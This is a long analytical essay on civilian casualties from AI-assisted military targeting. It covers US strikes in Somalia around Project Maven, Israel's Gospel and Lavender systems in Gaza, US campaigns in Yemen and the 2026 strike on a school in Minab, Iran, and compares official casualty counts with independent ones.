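American forces had been attacking al-Shabaab, the Islamist group that controls much of southern Somalia, for a decade before Maven arrived. Obama's near-certainty rule applied there until March 2017, when President Trump exempted parts of the country by declaring them an "area of active hostilities". According to Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019), the new rules reportedly let troops attack anyone they were "reasonably certain" belonged to an armed group, and accept any civilian deaths that the law of war allowed. American strikes rose from 14 in 2016 to 35 in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019.

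Donald Bolduc, a retired brigadier general who commanded special operations in Africa until June 2017, told Amnesty that troops could now attack a man based on his age, sex, location and closeness to known al-Shabaab members. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) said this did not reflect its standards. A former strike cell analyst who had also worked in Afghanistan told The Intercept that crews had to meet fewer conditions before attacking in Africa.

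In March 2019 AFRICOM said that its more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reported that the command believed it had killed about 800 al-Shabaab fighters. It was unlikely that so many strikes had killed no civilians, as it had been when Brennan made the same claim earlier about Pakistan.

Amnesty published its findings the same day. It had investigated five strikes in Lower Shabelle, the region around the capital, and concluded that they had killed 14 civilians and injured eight. It attributed four of the strikes to the United States and considered the fifth "most plausibly" American. In October 2017 a missile aimed at a vehicle missed and killed two people in a roadside settlement before a second missile hit the vehicle. A month later a guided munition killed three farmers near the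 village of Darusalaam. They had lain down under a tree after irrigating their fields into the night, as farmers there commonly do.

AFRICOM confirmed carrying out four of the strikes but said civilian casualties did "not appear likely", citing intelligence it could not disclose. It said the men at Darusalaam had been awake and were members of al-Shabaab, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Airstrikes Are Killing Civilians in Somalia*. Amnesty had consistent testimony from 18 people that the men were not.

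Neither AFRICOM nor Amnesty had visited the sites, because al-Shabaab controlled them. AFRICOM warned that the group coerced villagers into making false claims and circulated old or doctored footage. Amnesty reduced that risk by interviewing 65 witnesses and survivors in person or by encrypted calls from outside al-Shabaab's territory. AFRICOM interviewed nobody. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) describes a review of 37 casualty reports that the command had assessed in Somalia and Libya without speaking to any civilian witnesses. Video and intercepts can show that a man met al-Shabaab members, but his neighbours are usually better placed to know whether he belonged to the group.

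In April 2019 AFRICOM admitted that a strike near El Buur a year earlier had killed a woman and a child. It had originally reported killing five "terrorists". Amnesty's report had not covered that strike. A Pentagon inquiry, which The Intercept (2023) later published, found that the personnel had followed standard procedures. After a strike near Jilib in February 2020, AFRICOM announced one dead terrorist and no civilian casualties, but Somali media named a 17-year-old girl, Nurto Kusow, as the victim. In July AFRICOM acknowledged one civilian death and three injuries, as AP's *US military says airstrike killed civilian in Somalia* (2020) reported.

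| Date | Official count | Independent count | Undercount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 0 | 14 (Amnesty, five strikes) | undefined |
| February 2020 | 2 | 71 to 139 (Airwars, since 2007) | 36 to 70 |
| December 2025 | 5 | 91 to 167 (Airwars, since 2007) | 18 to 33 |

The factors exaggerate AFRICOM's own error somewhat, because Airwars also counts CIA attacks and ground raids. But Airwars' range leaves out many claims. For the last row, its *US Forces in Somalia* excludes at least 89 reported deaths with only one source and at least 53 more for which responsibility is disputed. AFRICOM's figure of five could be close to the truth only if AFRICOM were right about nearly every contested case.

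The gap can no longer be tracked, because AFRICOM stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025. It has announced at least 104 strikes in 2026, a record, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

### Before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept compared the two years before Maven reached Somalia with the two years after. The rates below follow from the figures in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

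| Alleged American strikes in Somalia | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 9 (1 in 7) | about 31 (just over 1 in 5) |
| Deaths per harmful strike | 2.8 | 2.5 |

At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

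Chance is very unlikely to explain the rise in harmful strikes from 9 to 31. If the expected number had been the same in both periods, so uneven a split would occur less than once in 1,000 times. But the number of harmful strikes would rise with the total number of strikes even if each strike was no more dangerous. The share of strikes that caused harm rose from 14 to 20 per cent, and a gap at least that wide would arise by chance roughly three times in ten if the risk per strike had not changed. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of four percentage points to a rise of 17. Reliably detecting a change from 14 to 20 per cent would take nearly 600 strikes in each period.

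Trump's order of March 2017 also changed the rules nine months before Maven, so the "before" period mixes strikes under the old and new rules. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the risk per strike. A fairer comparison would separate the strikes before March 2017, those from March to December and those after, though it would leave even fewer strikes in each group.

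No one outside the military knows which strikes involved Maven. If troops at Baledogle left it disconnected for months, many of the 153 strikes did not involve AI. Shabibi concedes that it is close to impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw conclusions.

The comparison is more useful as a test of the promise. If Maven had halved the share of strikes that harmed civilians and nothing else had changed, about 11 of the 153 strikes would have harmed civilians, but Airwars recorded about 31 that did. Either Maven did not halve that share, or looser rules and other changes more than offset the reduction.

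### Gaza: the Gospel and Lavender

Israel moved from using AI to detect objects to using it to score people, on a much larger scale. Its army had used AI to find targets during an 11-day war in Gaza in May 2021, which officers called the first AI war. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist group that governed Gaza, led an attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel, and Israel began a far bigger campaign in response.

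The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* describes three main tools that Israeli forces used. The Gospel proposed buildings to attack, Lavender identified people as suspected members of Hamas or other armed groups, and Where's Daddy tracked suspects through their phones.

In November 2023 the army said on its website that the Gospel produced targets "at a fast pace", and described the resulting attacks as precise, with minimal harm to people who were not involved. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said earlier that year that analysts used to find 50 targets in Gaza in a year, while the system could produce 100 in a day. The army reported hitting 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day.

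Other statements and figures fit poorly with the claim of precision. In the first days of the war, the army's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said the emphasis was on damage, not accuracy. In December 2023 CNN reported an American intelligence assessment that 40 to 45 per cent of the 29,000 air-to-ground munitions Israel had used were unguided. Pilots can aim unguided bombs fairly well from a low dive, but the bombs still miss by more than guided ones do.

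The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham revealed Lavender in April 2024, after interviewing six intelligence officers for +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. The officers said the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Changing phones often or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score. In the first weeks of the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, equal to about one in 15 of Gaza's men between 18 and 64.

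The officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that pace, reviewing all 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The army often attacked the men at home at night, because they were easier to find there, and used unguided bombs on junior ones to save expensive weapons. Two of the officers said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and more than 100 for some senior commanders. A New York Times investigation cited by the Arab Reform Initiative similarly found that Israel had raised its limit on civilian deaths per strike from 10 to 20 and allowed more than 100 case by case.

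The army denied having an AI system that identified militants or predicted who was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that analysts examined each target independently, and that the army did not attack when the expected civilian harm was excessive. The description of Lavender as a database is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture that +972 and the Guardian later reported. In it, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described software that started from known militants, ranked other people by similarity and applied a threshold. The officer stressed that people made the final decisions. The army's claim about analysts' checks is harder to test, because the evidence against it comes from anonymous officers. Their account is detailed and broadly agrees with the Times's, but it mainly concerns the first weeks of the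 war.

### What a 10 per cent error rate means

According to Abraham's sources, the army approved Lavender for wide use about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. If the same rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people on the list had no real connection to the group. If the sample had 300 names and 30 errors, the true error rate could be about 7 to 14 per cent, or 2,600 to 5,200 people.

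The rate would also change with the cut-off. Lowering the required score adds people who look less like known militants, so a larger share of them will be innocent. One of the officers said the number of names kept changing because it depended on where commanders set the cut-off. A rate measured at one cut-off is therefore a poor guide to the list's accuracy on a day when the army wanted more targets. The rate depends, too, on what the check was looking for. Someone "affiliated with Hamas" might be a police officer or a clerk, whom the law of armed conflict generally treats as a civilian, and a check on affiliation would have counted that person as correctly identified.

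But the wrong names probably caused only a small part of the deaths. The limit on accepted civilian deaths, which people set, matters far more than the error rate. In a hypothetical example, an army attacks 1,000 marked men at home, 100 of them wrongly, and each attack also kills three bystanders. The 100 mistaken attacks kill 400 civilians, and the 900 correct ones kill 2,700. Perfect identification would prevent at most 400 of the 3,100 deaths, or 13 per cent. If the army instead accepted an average of one bystander death per attack and made just as many mistakes, 1,100 civilians would die.

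### Counting the dead in Gaza

Gaza's Health Ministry, part of the Hamas-run government, keeps the main count of deaths. It first used hospital and morgue records, and later also added deaths that families reported and a committee reviewed. It periodically publishes a list of names, ages, sexes and identity numbers, which Israel can check because it controls the Palestinian population registry. The total had passed 67,000 by the ceasefire of October 2025.

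Israel has objected that Hamas controls Gaza's health ministry and that the ministry's list of the dead does not separate fighters from civilians. Supporters of Israel found that the ministry had dropped more than 3,000 names from an earlier version of the list. The ministry said it was removing entries it could not confirm. A careful compiler should do this, but the removals show that some early entries were wrong. For the 2014 war, the ministry's total of 2,310 deaths was close to the United Nations' 2,251 and Israel's own 2,125. In January 2026 Israeli newspapers reported that the army had accepted a total of about 70,000 deaths for the recent war, though its spokesman said the reports did not reflect official data.

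Two studies suggest that the ministry counted too few deaths. In a January 2025 paper in The Lancet, Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues matched names across the hospital lists, the ministry's online survey of families and social media obituaries to estimate how many deaths were missing from all three. For *Gaza Mortality Survey*, Michael Spagat and colleagues interviewed 2,000 households around the start of 2025 and asked who had died. Interviewers could not enter the north or Rafah, so they sampled people who had fled those areas.

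| Study | Period from 7 October 2023 | Estimated violent deaths (95 per cent interval) | Ministry's count at the time | Estimate divided by ministry's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List matching, The Lancet | to 30 June 2024 | 64,260 (55,298 to 78,525) | 37,877 | 1.7 |
| Household survey | to 5 January 2025 | 75,200 (63,600 to 86,800) | about 45,800 | 1.6 |

List matching and household surveys have different weaknesses, so their close agreement is good evidence that the ministry had missed at least a third of the deaths. The ministry recorded some of these deaths late, and it later raised its figure for the survey's period to about 49,100. The survey also estimated about 8,500 more deaths from illness and other non-violent causes than would be expected in peacetime. Neither study's data showed whose weapon had killed each person, and a small share of the dead were probably killed by Palestinian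 rockets that fell short or by Hamas.

### How many of the dead were civilians

In May 2024 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that about 14,000 fighters and 16,000 civilians had died, which would make civilians 53 per cent of the total. By the end of June, Jamaluddine's team had collected the names of about 16,700 women, children and people aged 65 or over who had been killed. Even allowing for the six weeks between the two counts, Netanyahu's figure could be right only if almost no civilian men under 65 had died.

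In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a leaked Israeli military intelligence database that, in May, listed 8,900 named fighters from Hamas and its ally Islamic Jihad as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted about 53,000 deaths. On these figures, 83 per cent of the dead were civilians. The Israeli army told the Guardian that the figures were incorrect but did not say what was wrong with them.

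The database omits fighters whose bodies nobody identified and men who fought without being members. In January 2025 the army claimed to have killed about 20,000 fighters, which would make civilians 62 per cent of the same 53,000 dead. The ministry's total is also too low, and correcting it would raise the civilian share unless fighters made up a large share of the uncounted dead.

The ages and sexes of the dead provide a rough check. Men aged 18 to 64 are about a quarter of Gaza's population but 41 to 44 per cent of the dead in the two studies. If civilian men died at the same rate as other civilians, and every fighter was a man of that age, fighters would be 21 to 25 per cent of the dead and civilians 75 to 79 per cent. Civilian men may have faced greater risks than other civilians, by searching for food or digging for survivors, in which case the civilian share was higher. The 83 per cent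 is therefore close to what independent evidence suggests, and Israel's public figures are too low.

### What AI added

Abraham argues that AI let Israel "achieve the effective results of carpet bombing" while still claiming to attack individual, data-backed targets. In earlier wars, Israel's air force had run short of targets within weeks. A system that supplies 100 a day removes that limit, so it can increase deaths without making any attack less accurate. The Arab Reform Initiative's essay similarly argues that AI sped up the army's existing failures. An army without such tools could still have bombed heavily, as many have, but would have had more trouble presenting each attack as a strike on a known militant.

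Nobody can measure how many deaths the software added. Israel has not published which strikes began with a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender, so strikes made with AI cannot be compared with strikes made without it. The software's effect is also hard to separate from other causes. The army raised its limits on civilian casualties on the first day of the war, about two weeks before it approved Lavender for wide use. It was also attacking a crowded territory where Hamas fought from tunnels and among houses.

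The 2021 war is the closest available comparison, because the army already used the Gospel then. About 260 Palestinians died, and the United Nations judged about half of them to be civilians. The civilian share was much higher in the later war, so the Gospel alone can't explain the increase. The two wars differ in too many ways to show how much of the increase came from the higher limits, how much from Lavender and how much from the army's aim of destroying Hamas.

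## 2025 and 2026: the strikes on Yemen and Iran

In March 2025 the United States began Operation Rough Rider, a seven-week air campaign against the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls Yemen's capital and much of its north. The Houthis had been attacking ships in the Red Sea. On 17 April American forces bombed the fuel port at Ras Isa, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said the strike "was not intended to harm the people of Yemen". Ten days later it described the campaign as "ensuring lethal effects against the Houthis while minimizing risk to civilians". On 28 April an American strike killed dozens of African migrants in a detention centre in the northern city of Saada.

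### Yemen, strike by strike

In August 2026 the Pentagon accepted 153 civilian deaths from the campaign in its annual casualty report, which Congress requires. Airwars had counted at least 224 deaths in at least 30 incidents. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) compares the cases one by one.

| Strike (2025) | Pentagon | Outside count |
|---|---|---|
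| House in Sanaa, 6 April | 5 | 3 to 4 (Airwars) |
| Ras Isa port, 17 April | 80 | at least 84 (Airwars) |
| Detention centre, Saada, 28 April | 68 | 68, later revised to 61 (Houthi authorities) |
| All other strikes | 0 | roughly 70 (Airwars' total less the three strikes above) |

In earlier wars, official counts of civilian deaths were usually well below outside counts, even for strikes the military admitted. At Tokhar in Syria, Khan found five to 17 times as many civilian deaths as the Pentagon had accepted. For the three Yemeni strikes, the Pentagon's counts and the outside counts differ by a few deaths, and for the house in Sanaa the Pentagon's count is higher.

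The agreement between the Pentagon's counts and the outside counts would be stronger evidence if the two had come from separate investigations. Airwars had referred all three cases to the military, and the units involved had visited no sites and interviewed no witnesses. The Pentagon's count of 68 deaths at the detention centre also matches the number that Houthi authorities first announced. The military's reviewers therefore probably relied in part on the same local reports as the outside investigators. Still, once they accepted that a strike had killed civilians, they also accepted high death tolls, which reviewers of the war against the Islamic State often did not.

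The Pentagon's main failing is its choice of which cases to accept. It was still assessing 15 other Yemeni incidents when it reported. Even if it accepted deaths in all of them, it would have accepted none in about a dozen of the incidents Airwars recorded. The Pentagon also acknowledged one death each in Somalia and Iraq from earlier years. It accepted no deaths from the 2025 strikes in Nigeria and Syria, and its report omits the attacks on boats that the administration said were carrying drugs.

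Better guidance would not have prevented the two worst attacks. The port was the intended target, and most of the dead worked there. Human Rights Watch called the port attack an apparent war crime. The strike on the detention centre resulted from a mistake about what the building was or who was in it. The compound's use was publicly known, and a Saudi-led coalition air strike had killed dozens of detainees there in January 2022.

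By the Pentagon's figures, more than 1,000 strikes on Yemen killed an average of about 0.15 civilians per strike. That is between four and five times the rate the American-led coalition had reported for Iraq by late 2017. The comparison is rough, because the figure for Iraq was far too low and two attacks account for nearly all of the Yemen figure. But the Pentagon's own count makes it hard to accept that Central Command minimized the risk to civilians.

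### What officials said about Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Airwars found that more targets were attacked in the opening days than at the start of other recent American or Israeli campaigns, including the one in Gaza. The White House claimed that all the targets were legitimate military ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

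Particle's news summary *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, as saying that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets. He insisted that people gave the approval. On 12 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, spoke at a conference held by Palantir about how the company's Maven Smart System was used in Iran. Maven gathered intelligence on one screen and worked out which unit was best placed to attack a target, and with what weapons.

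By then Cooper's command was facing questions about an American missile that, on the first morning, had destroyed a primary school in Minab, a southern Iranian city near the Strait of Hormuz.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school occupied a building that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The New York Times (2026) examined satellite images and found that a fence separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was added on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Officials told the newspaper that the building had not always been used as a school, and it is unclear exactly when the school opened.

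The school was easy to find. Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, *When Intelligence Fails*, notes that the school had been online for years. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti's Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which keeps the Pentagon's target files, still labelled the building as military. According to press reports that 25 Democratic senators summarised in a July 2026 letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the main target database. Other people reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody updated the database. According to The Decoder, the agency oversaw both an old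 target database and its replacement, and the move to the new one was behind schedule.

Officers at Central Command created the coordinates from the old file. They are supposed to check older data against recent satellite images, and in March investigators did not know why nobody had. CNN later reported that the target-development software contained repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* recounts. In another CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen quoted sources who said that senior commanders had bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

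Lack of time is a poor excuse for strikes on fixed buildings in a war the administration had spent weeks planning. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare a target's file with its latest satellite image, 50 analysts could check 1,000 targets in ten hours. The New York Times reported that the two intelligence agencies involved have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts helping military commands develop targets.

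It is still uncertain what the planners thought the building was. On 11 March The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted one person who said it had been on the approved list as a factory. A second person said an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but did not know whether officials had confused the two.

### The morning of 28 February

AP (2026) reconstructed the morning from interviews, video and satellite images. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 on a Saturday, a school day in Iran, and teachers in Minab telephoned parents to collect their children. At 10.15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was on his way. The first father heard the explosions about ten minutes later.

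The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile. A United Nations fact-finding mission placed the strike between 10.30 and 11.30, while Just Security placed it between 10.00 and 10.45. The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). It concluded that two missiles hit the school a short time apart, the first on the lower floor and the second on the upper floor, where children had moved. Just Security describes three missiles, the second of which hit a prayer room where the principal had gathered the pupils. AP could not establish how many struck the school itself.

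According to both detailed accounts, the second missile killed children who had survived the first. Just Security asks whether anyone checked the result of the first missile before the others arrived, or whether planners had set the whole sequence in advance. Neither the Pentagon nor the UN mission has publicly answered this question.

The mission found that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile or blast from an attack on the base. The guidance therefore worked, but the target file had the wrong building, so accuracy made the outcome worse. In 1991 about as many Tomahawks failed to arrive as hit their targets, so a missile of that generation might well have missed the school.

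### Denials and the preliminary finding

Cohen's sources said that within a week the U.S. military had finished the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, which pointed to an American missile.

On 7 March President Trump said of the strike on the school, "In my opinion, based on what I've seen, that was done by Iran." He told reporters that Iranian munitions "have no accuracy whatsoever". His argument assumed that a missile would hit a school only if it had missed its target. The next day an Iranian news agency posted video of a Tomahawk hitting the base beside the school. The United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. On 9 March Trump said that he didn't know enough about the strike.

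On 11 March the Times reported that military investigators had found the United States responsible. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported the same for NPR. According to Reuters (2026), Cooper ordered a formal inquiry, which can lead to disciplinary action, under an officer from outside his command. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said it would "take as long as necessary".

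Trump's account kept changing. In June he said that "mistakes are made" in war, but also said of the school, "I don't think it was us." In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but suggested, without offering evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated.

### The inquiry that stayed closed

The outside officer submitted a report in April. On 19 May Cooper said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July Cohen found that nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts normally review all the intelligence about a strike. Central Command had also given only a handful of officers access to the inquiry's interviews, which might have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in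 Iran.

An American official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that it was taking time because it had to trace failures that went back years. Replacing the third stage is plausible, since the DIA would otherwise have been reviewing its own mistake. CNN's sources gave a less flattering reason. In 2025 the DIA's third-stage assessment of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. The White House was furious, and the DIA's director later lost his job.

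Bloomberg reported the inquiry's unpublished findings on 15 October, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article from the small outlet Crust News. The inquiry blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and overreliance on AI. Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections, though it had been nearly finished for months. By early December the Pentagon had still not released it. After the 2021 Kabul strike, the military admitted its mistake in less than three weeks.

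### The UN mission and the law

The UN mission, a panel of independent experts that the Human Rights Council created in 2022 to investigate abuses by Iran, published its report on 17 September. The mission interviewed 73 people and used satellite images, video and analysis of munitions. Iran ignored nearly three dozen requests for information, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), and the United States did not answer requests made in June.

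The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and, the same day, in the southern city of Lamerd. It said American missiles scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in Lamerd and killed 22 civilians. Central Command denied carrying out the Lamerd strike. The mission called the Minab school "clearly identifiable" and judged the failure to update the database to be worse than simple negligence. The State Department dismissed the report as not credible.

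Just Security had earlier taken a different view of the law. It thought that the strike broke the duty to verify targets, but that a war crimes prosecution would normally need proof of intent and knowledge, which an error in an old database does not provide. It suggested that a court martial for dereliction of duty was more realistic. Human Rights Watch's March statement, *Iran*, uses a lower threshold for war crimes, under which recklessness can be enough.

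The reported warnings to commanders that the files were old matter most to this disagreement. Nothing published so far indicates that anyone told commanders the building was a school, so the evidence supports recklessness better than intent.

### How many died in Minab

The Pentagon has published no death toll for the school, so there is no official American count to divide into the others.

| Source | Deaths at the school |
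|---|---|
| Doctors at the local hospital, same day | at least 108 bodies |
| Iranian officials, early March | at least 175 |
| Iranian state media | 168 |
| Airwars, by mid-2026 | 157 to 168 |
| UN mission, September | at least 156 |
| Minab prosecutor, final count | 156 |

The doctors warned that their figure was too low because many bodies were in pieces. Two other figures fall within the table's range. In March, Bowman and colleagues reported at least 165 deaths, and *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials.

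Some reports attribute a higher total of 182 dead (168 children and 14 adults) to Iranian state media, but this is almost certainly a mistake. State media's 168 was probably the total, which someone later misread as the number of children. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name: 123 children and 34 adults, 26 of them school staff. The prosecutor's list has 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Many early reports also called the site a girls' school, but the pupils on the prosecutor's list were 73 boys and 47 girls.

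Iran had strong reason to inflate the toll and used the deaths heavily for propaganda. Its national football team wore pins with the number 168. But its officials' final count is the lowest in the table except for the hospital's first tally, and it is within one death of the number of names that Airwars collected from London. The early numbers were too high by about an eighth at most, and 156 or 157 is probably close to the truth.

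Other strikes in the war have received less attention. In September Amnesty International (2026) called for investigations of American and Israeli attacks on crowded parts of Tehran in March, which killed and injured dozens of civilians. It also noted reports of civilian casualties in an American attack on 1 September on a wedding in Hormozgan, the province that includes Minab. Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out, so any national casualty total will be less reliable than the one for the school.

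### What part AI played

The language model in the dispute is Claude, which the Pentagon used inside Maven during a public quarrel with Claude's maker, Anthropic. Sources disagree about whether Claude proposed targets. Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The New York Times wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to find points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti described a smaller role, in which language models scan and summarise documents while Maven can suggest targets and rank ways to attack them.

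These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If software reads thousands of reports and lists points of interest, it influences which sites an officer considers, even if only the officer can formally nominate a target. But nobody has published records of what Claude or Maven displayed about Minab, so outsiders cannot tell whether either played any part in the strike on the school.

The evidence that people caused the error is strong. The DIA had listed the building as a military site long before the war, and planners choose fixed targets like it in advance from lists built up over decades. Albergotti's sources said that the military used AI mostly to find moving or unknown targets. Officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Lawfare published an argument that the real fault lay in the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, whatever software it used. Reviewers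 also trusted a bad file before the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which did not involve AI.

Albergotti went further and argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because software can compare satellite images or search the internet much faster than people. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts favour automatic checks against services such as Google Maps, which could well have flagged the school. But software that starts from the target file would repeat the error, and Just Security warns that it could also make an old label look newly confirmed. The military's software had issued warnings, which commanders reportedly bypassed, so more warnings would help only if somebody had to act on them.

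The case against AI concerns speed and scale. Albergotti reports that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, and he worries that reviewers will not keep up. If one file in 1,000 wrongly labels a civilian building as military, an attacker will hit on average 0.1 such buildings when striking 100 targets and five when striking 5,000. Faster planning also leaves a doubtful analyst less time to speak up. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, warned against "short-circuiting critical human review".

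Bloomberg's account of the unpublished report, which found overreliance on AI, strengthens the evidence for this second view. The finding came seven months after officials had played down the role of technology, and the inquiry had interviewed people involved in the strike. "Overreliance" could mean that Maven suggested the school as a target, that officers took its display as proof that someone had checked the file, or only that the software produced more targets than people could examine. The first would contradict much of what officials said in March. The other two would be consistent with it, since the bad label would still have come from people.

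According to public information, the established causes are outdated files and the decision to ignore the warnings. AI probably contributed by increasing the number of targets and the pace. It is still unknown whether software selected the school.

Cooper's assurance that people approved the targets is probably true of Minab. The strike went through a chain of command that included intelligence officers, lawyers and commanders. But their file described the building as military, and a lawyer relying on that wrong label will find nothing unlawful about the target. Human approval protects civilians from mistakes in the data only if the people approving have time and reason to look beyond it.

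### The civilian-harm plan and its centre

The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence might have looked into the strikes. It opened in 2023 to train staff, advise commands and improve how the military investigates civilian deaths. The center resulted from the Pentagon's August 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, which followed the Kabul strike and Khan's articles.

According to an unreleased Pentagon report described by Turse (2026) in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, the centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, seven civilians and two members of the military. The centre had trained 212 people before the cuts. It scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Officials told Turse that the centre still had nine staff in July 2026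 and that the Pentagon kept them from investigating major incidents such as Minab.

The most specific evidence that the cuts mattered concerns the Pentagon's no-strike lists, which record schools, hospitals, mosques and other protected places. Wes Bryant, the centre's former chief of civilian harm assessments, told AP that the centre had been updating these lists and that the cuts stopped the work. An updated list might have included the Minab school, giving planners a second source that contradicted the target file. An anonymous former Pentagon official called the bombing a natural result of the staff cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

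Both men are former officials criticising the administration they left, and Bryant lost his job in the cuts. Their case also has gaps. Bryant says everyone knew the list was out of date while he worked there, so the centre had not yet fixed it even with 40 staff. The analyst's note about the school had been in the wrong tool since 2019, including when the centre had the most staff. An office that advises commanders also could not have forced them to heed warnings they were choosing to bypass.

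Casualty figures cannot settle the question, because the centre worked at full strength too briefly, and during too few American strikes, to give a baseline. The campaign in Yemen took place while the centre was losing staff. By Airwars' count, it killed nearly as many civilians in seven weeks as American strikes there had killed in the previous 20 years, but it also involved far more strikes than earlier American operations in the country.

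The cuts therefore removed a real chance of catching the error in Minab, though probably a small one by the time the war began. They may matter more after strikes. The Pentagon's remaining specialists have had no part in explaining how the military came to bomb a school that anyone could find online.

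## What the comparisons add up to, and why claims and counts diverged

Since the Second World War, official claims about precision and civilian deaths have been wrong by very different amounts. In the table, the ratio for weapons is the claimed result divided by the result that later checks supported, except for the bombsight, where it is the error in combat divided by the error on the practice range. The ratio for civilian deaths, the undercount factor, is the independent count divided by the official one. The range for Yemen includes a third independent count, the Yemen Data Project's 238 deaths, reported in *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026).

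| Claim | Later figure | Who checked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombsights, Second World War: half of bombs within about 400 feet | Half within about 1,760 feet | US Strategic Bombing Survey | 4.4 |
| North Vietnam's trucks, 1965 to 1971: 54,300 destroyed | 23,000 to 30,000 lost | CIA | 1.8 to 2.4 |
| F-117, 1991: 80 per cent of bombs hit | 55 to 70 per cent | GAO | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Tomahawk, 1991: 85 per cent hit | About half | Center for Naval Analyses and DIA | 1.7 |
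| Patriot, 1991: 96 per cent success | Some evidence of success in 9 to 25 per cent | GAO | 4 to 11 |
| Kosovo, 1999: 120 tanks destroyed | 14 to 26 wrecks | Ground surveys | 5 to 9 |
| Kosovo, 1999: 20 to 30 incidents of civilian harm | 90 with deaths | Human Rights Watch | 3 to 4.5 |
| Drones and other strikes, 2009 to 2015: 64 to 116 civilian deaths | 380 to 801 | Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 3.3 to 12.5 |
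| Iraq, 2014 to 2017: one strike in 157 killed civilians | One in five, in three places | Khan and Gopal | 31 |
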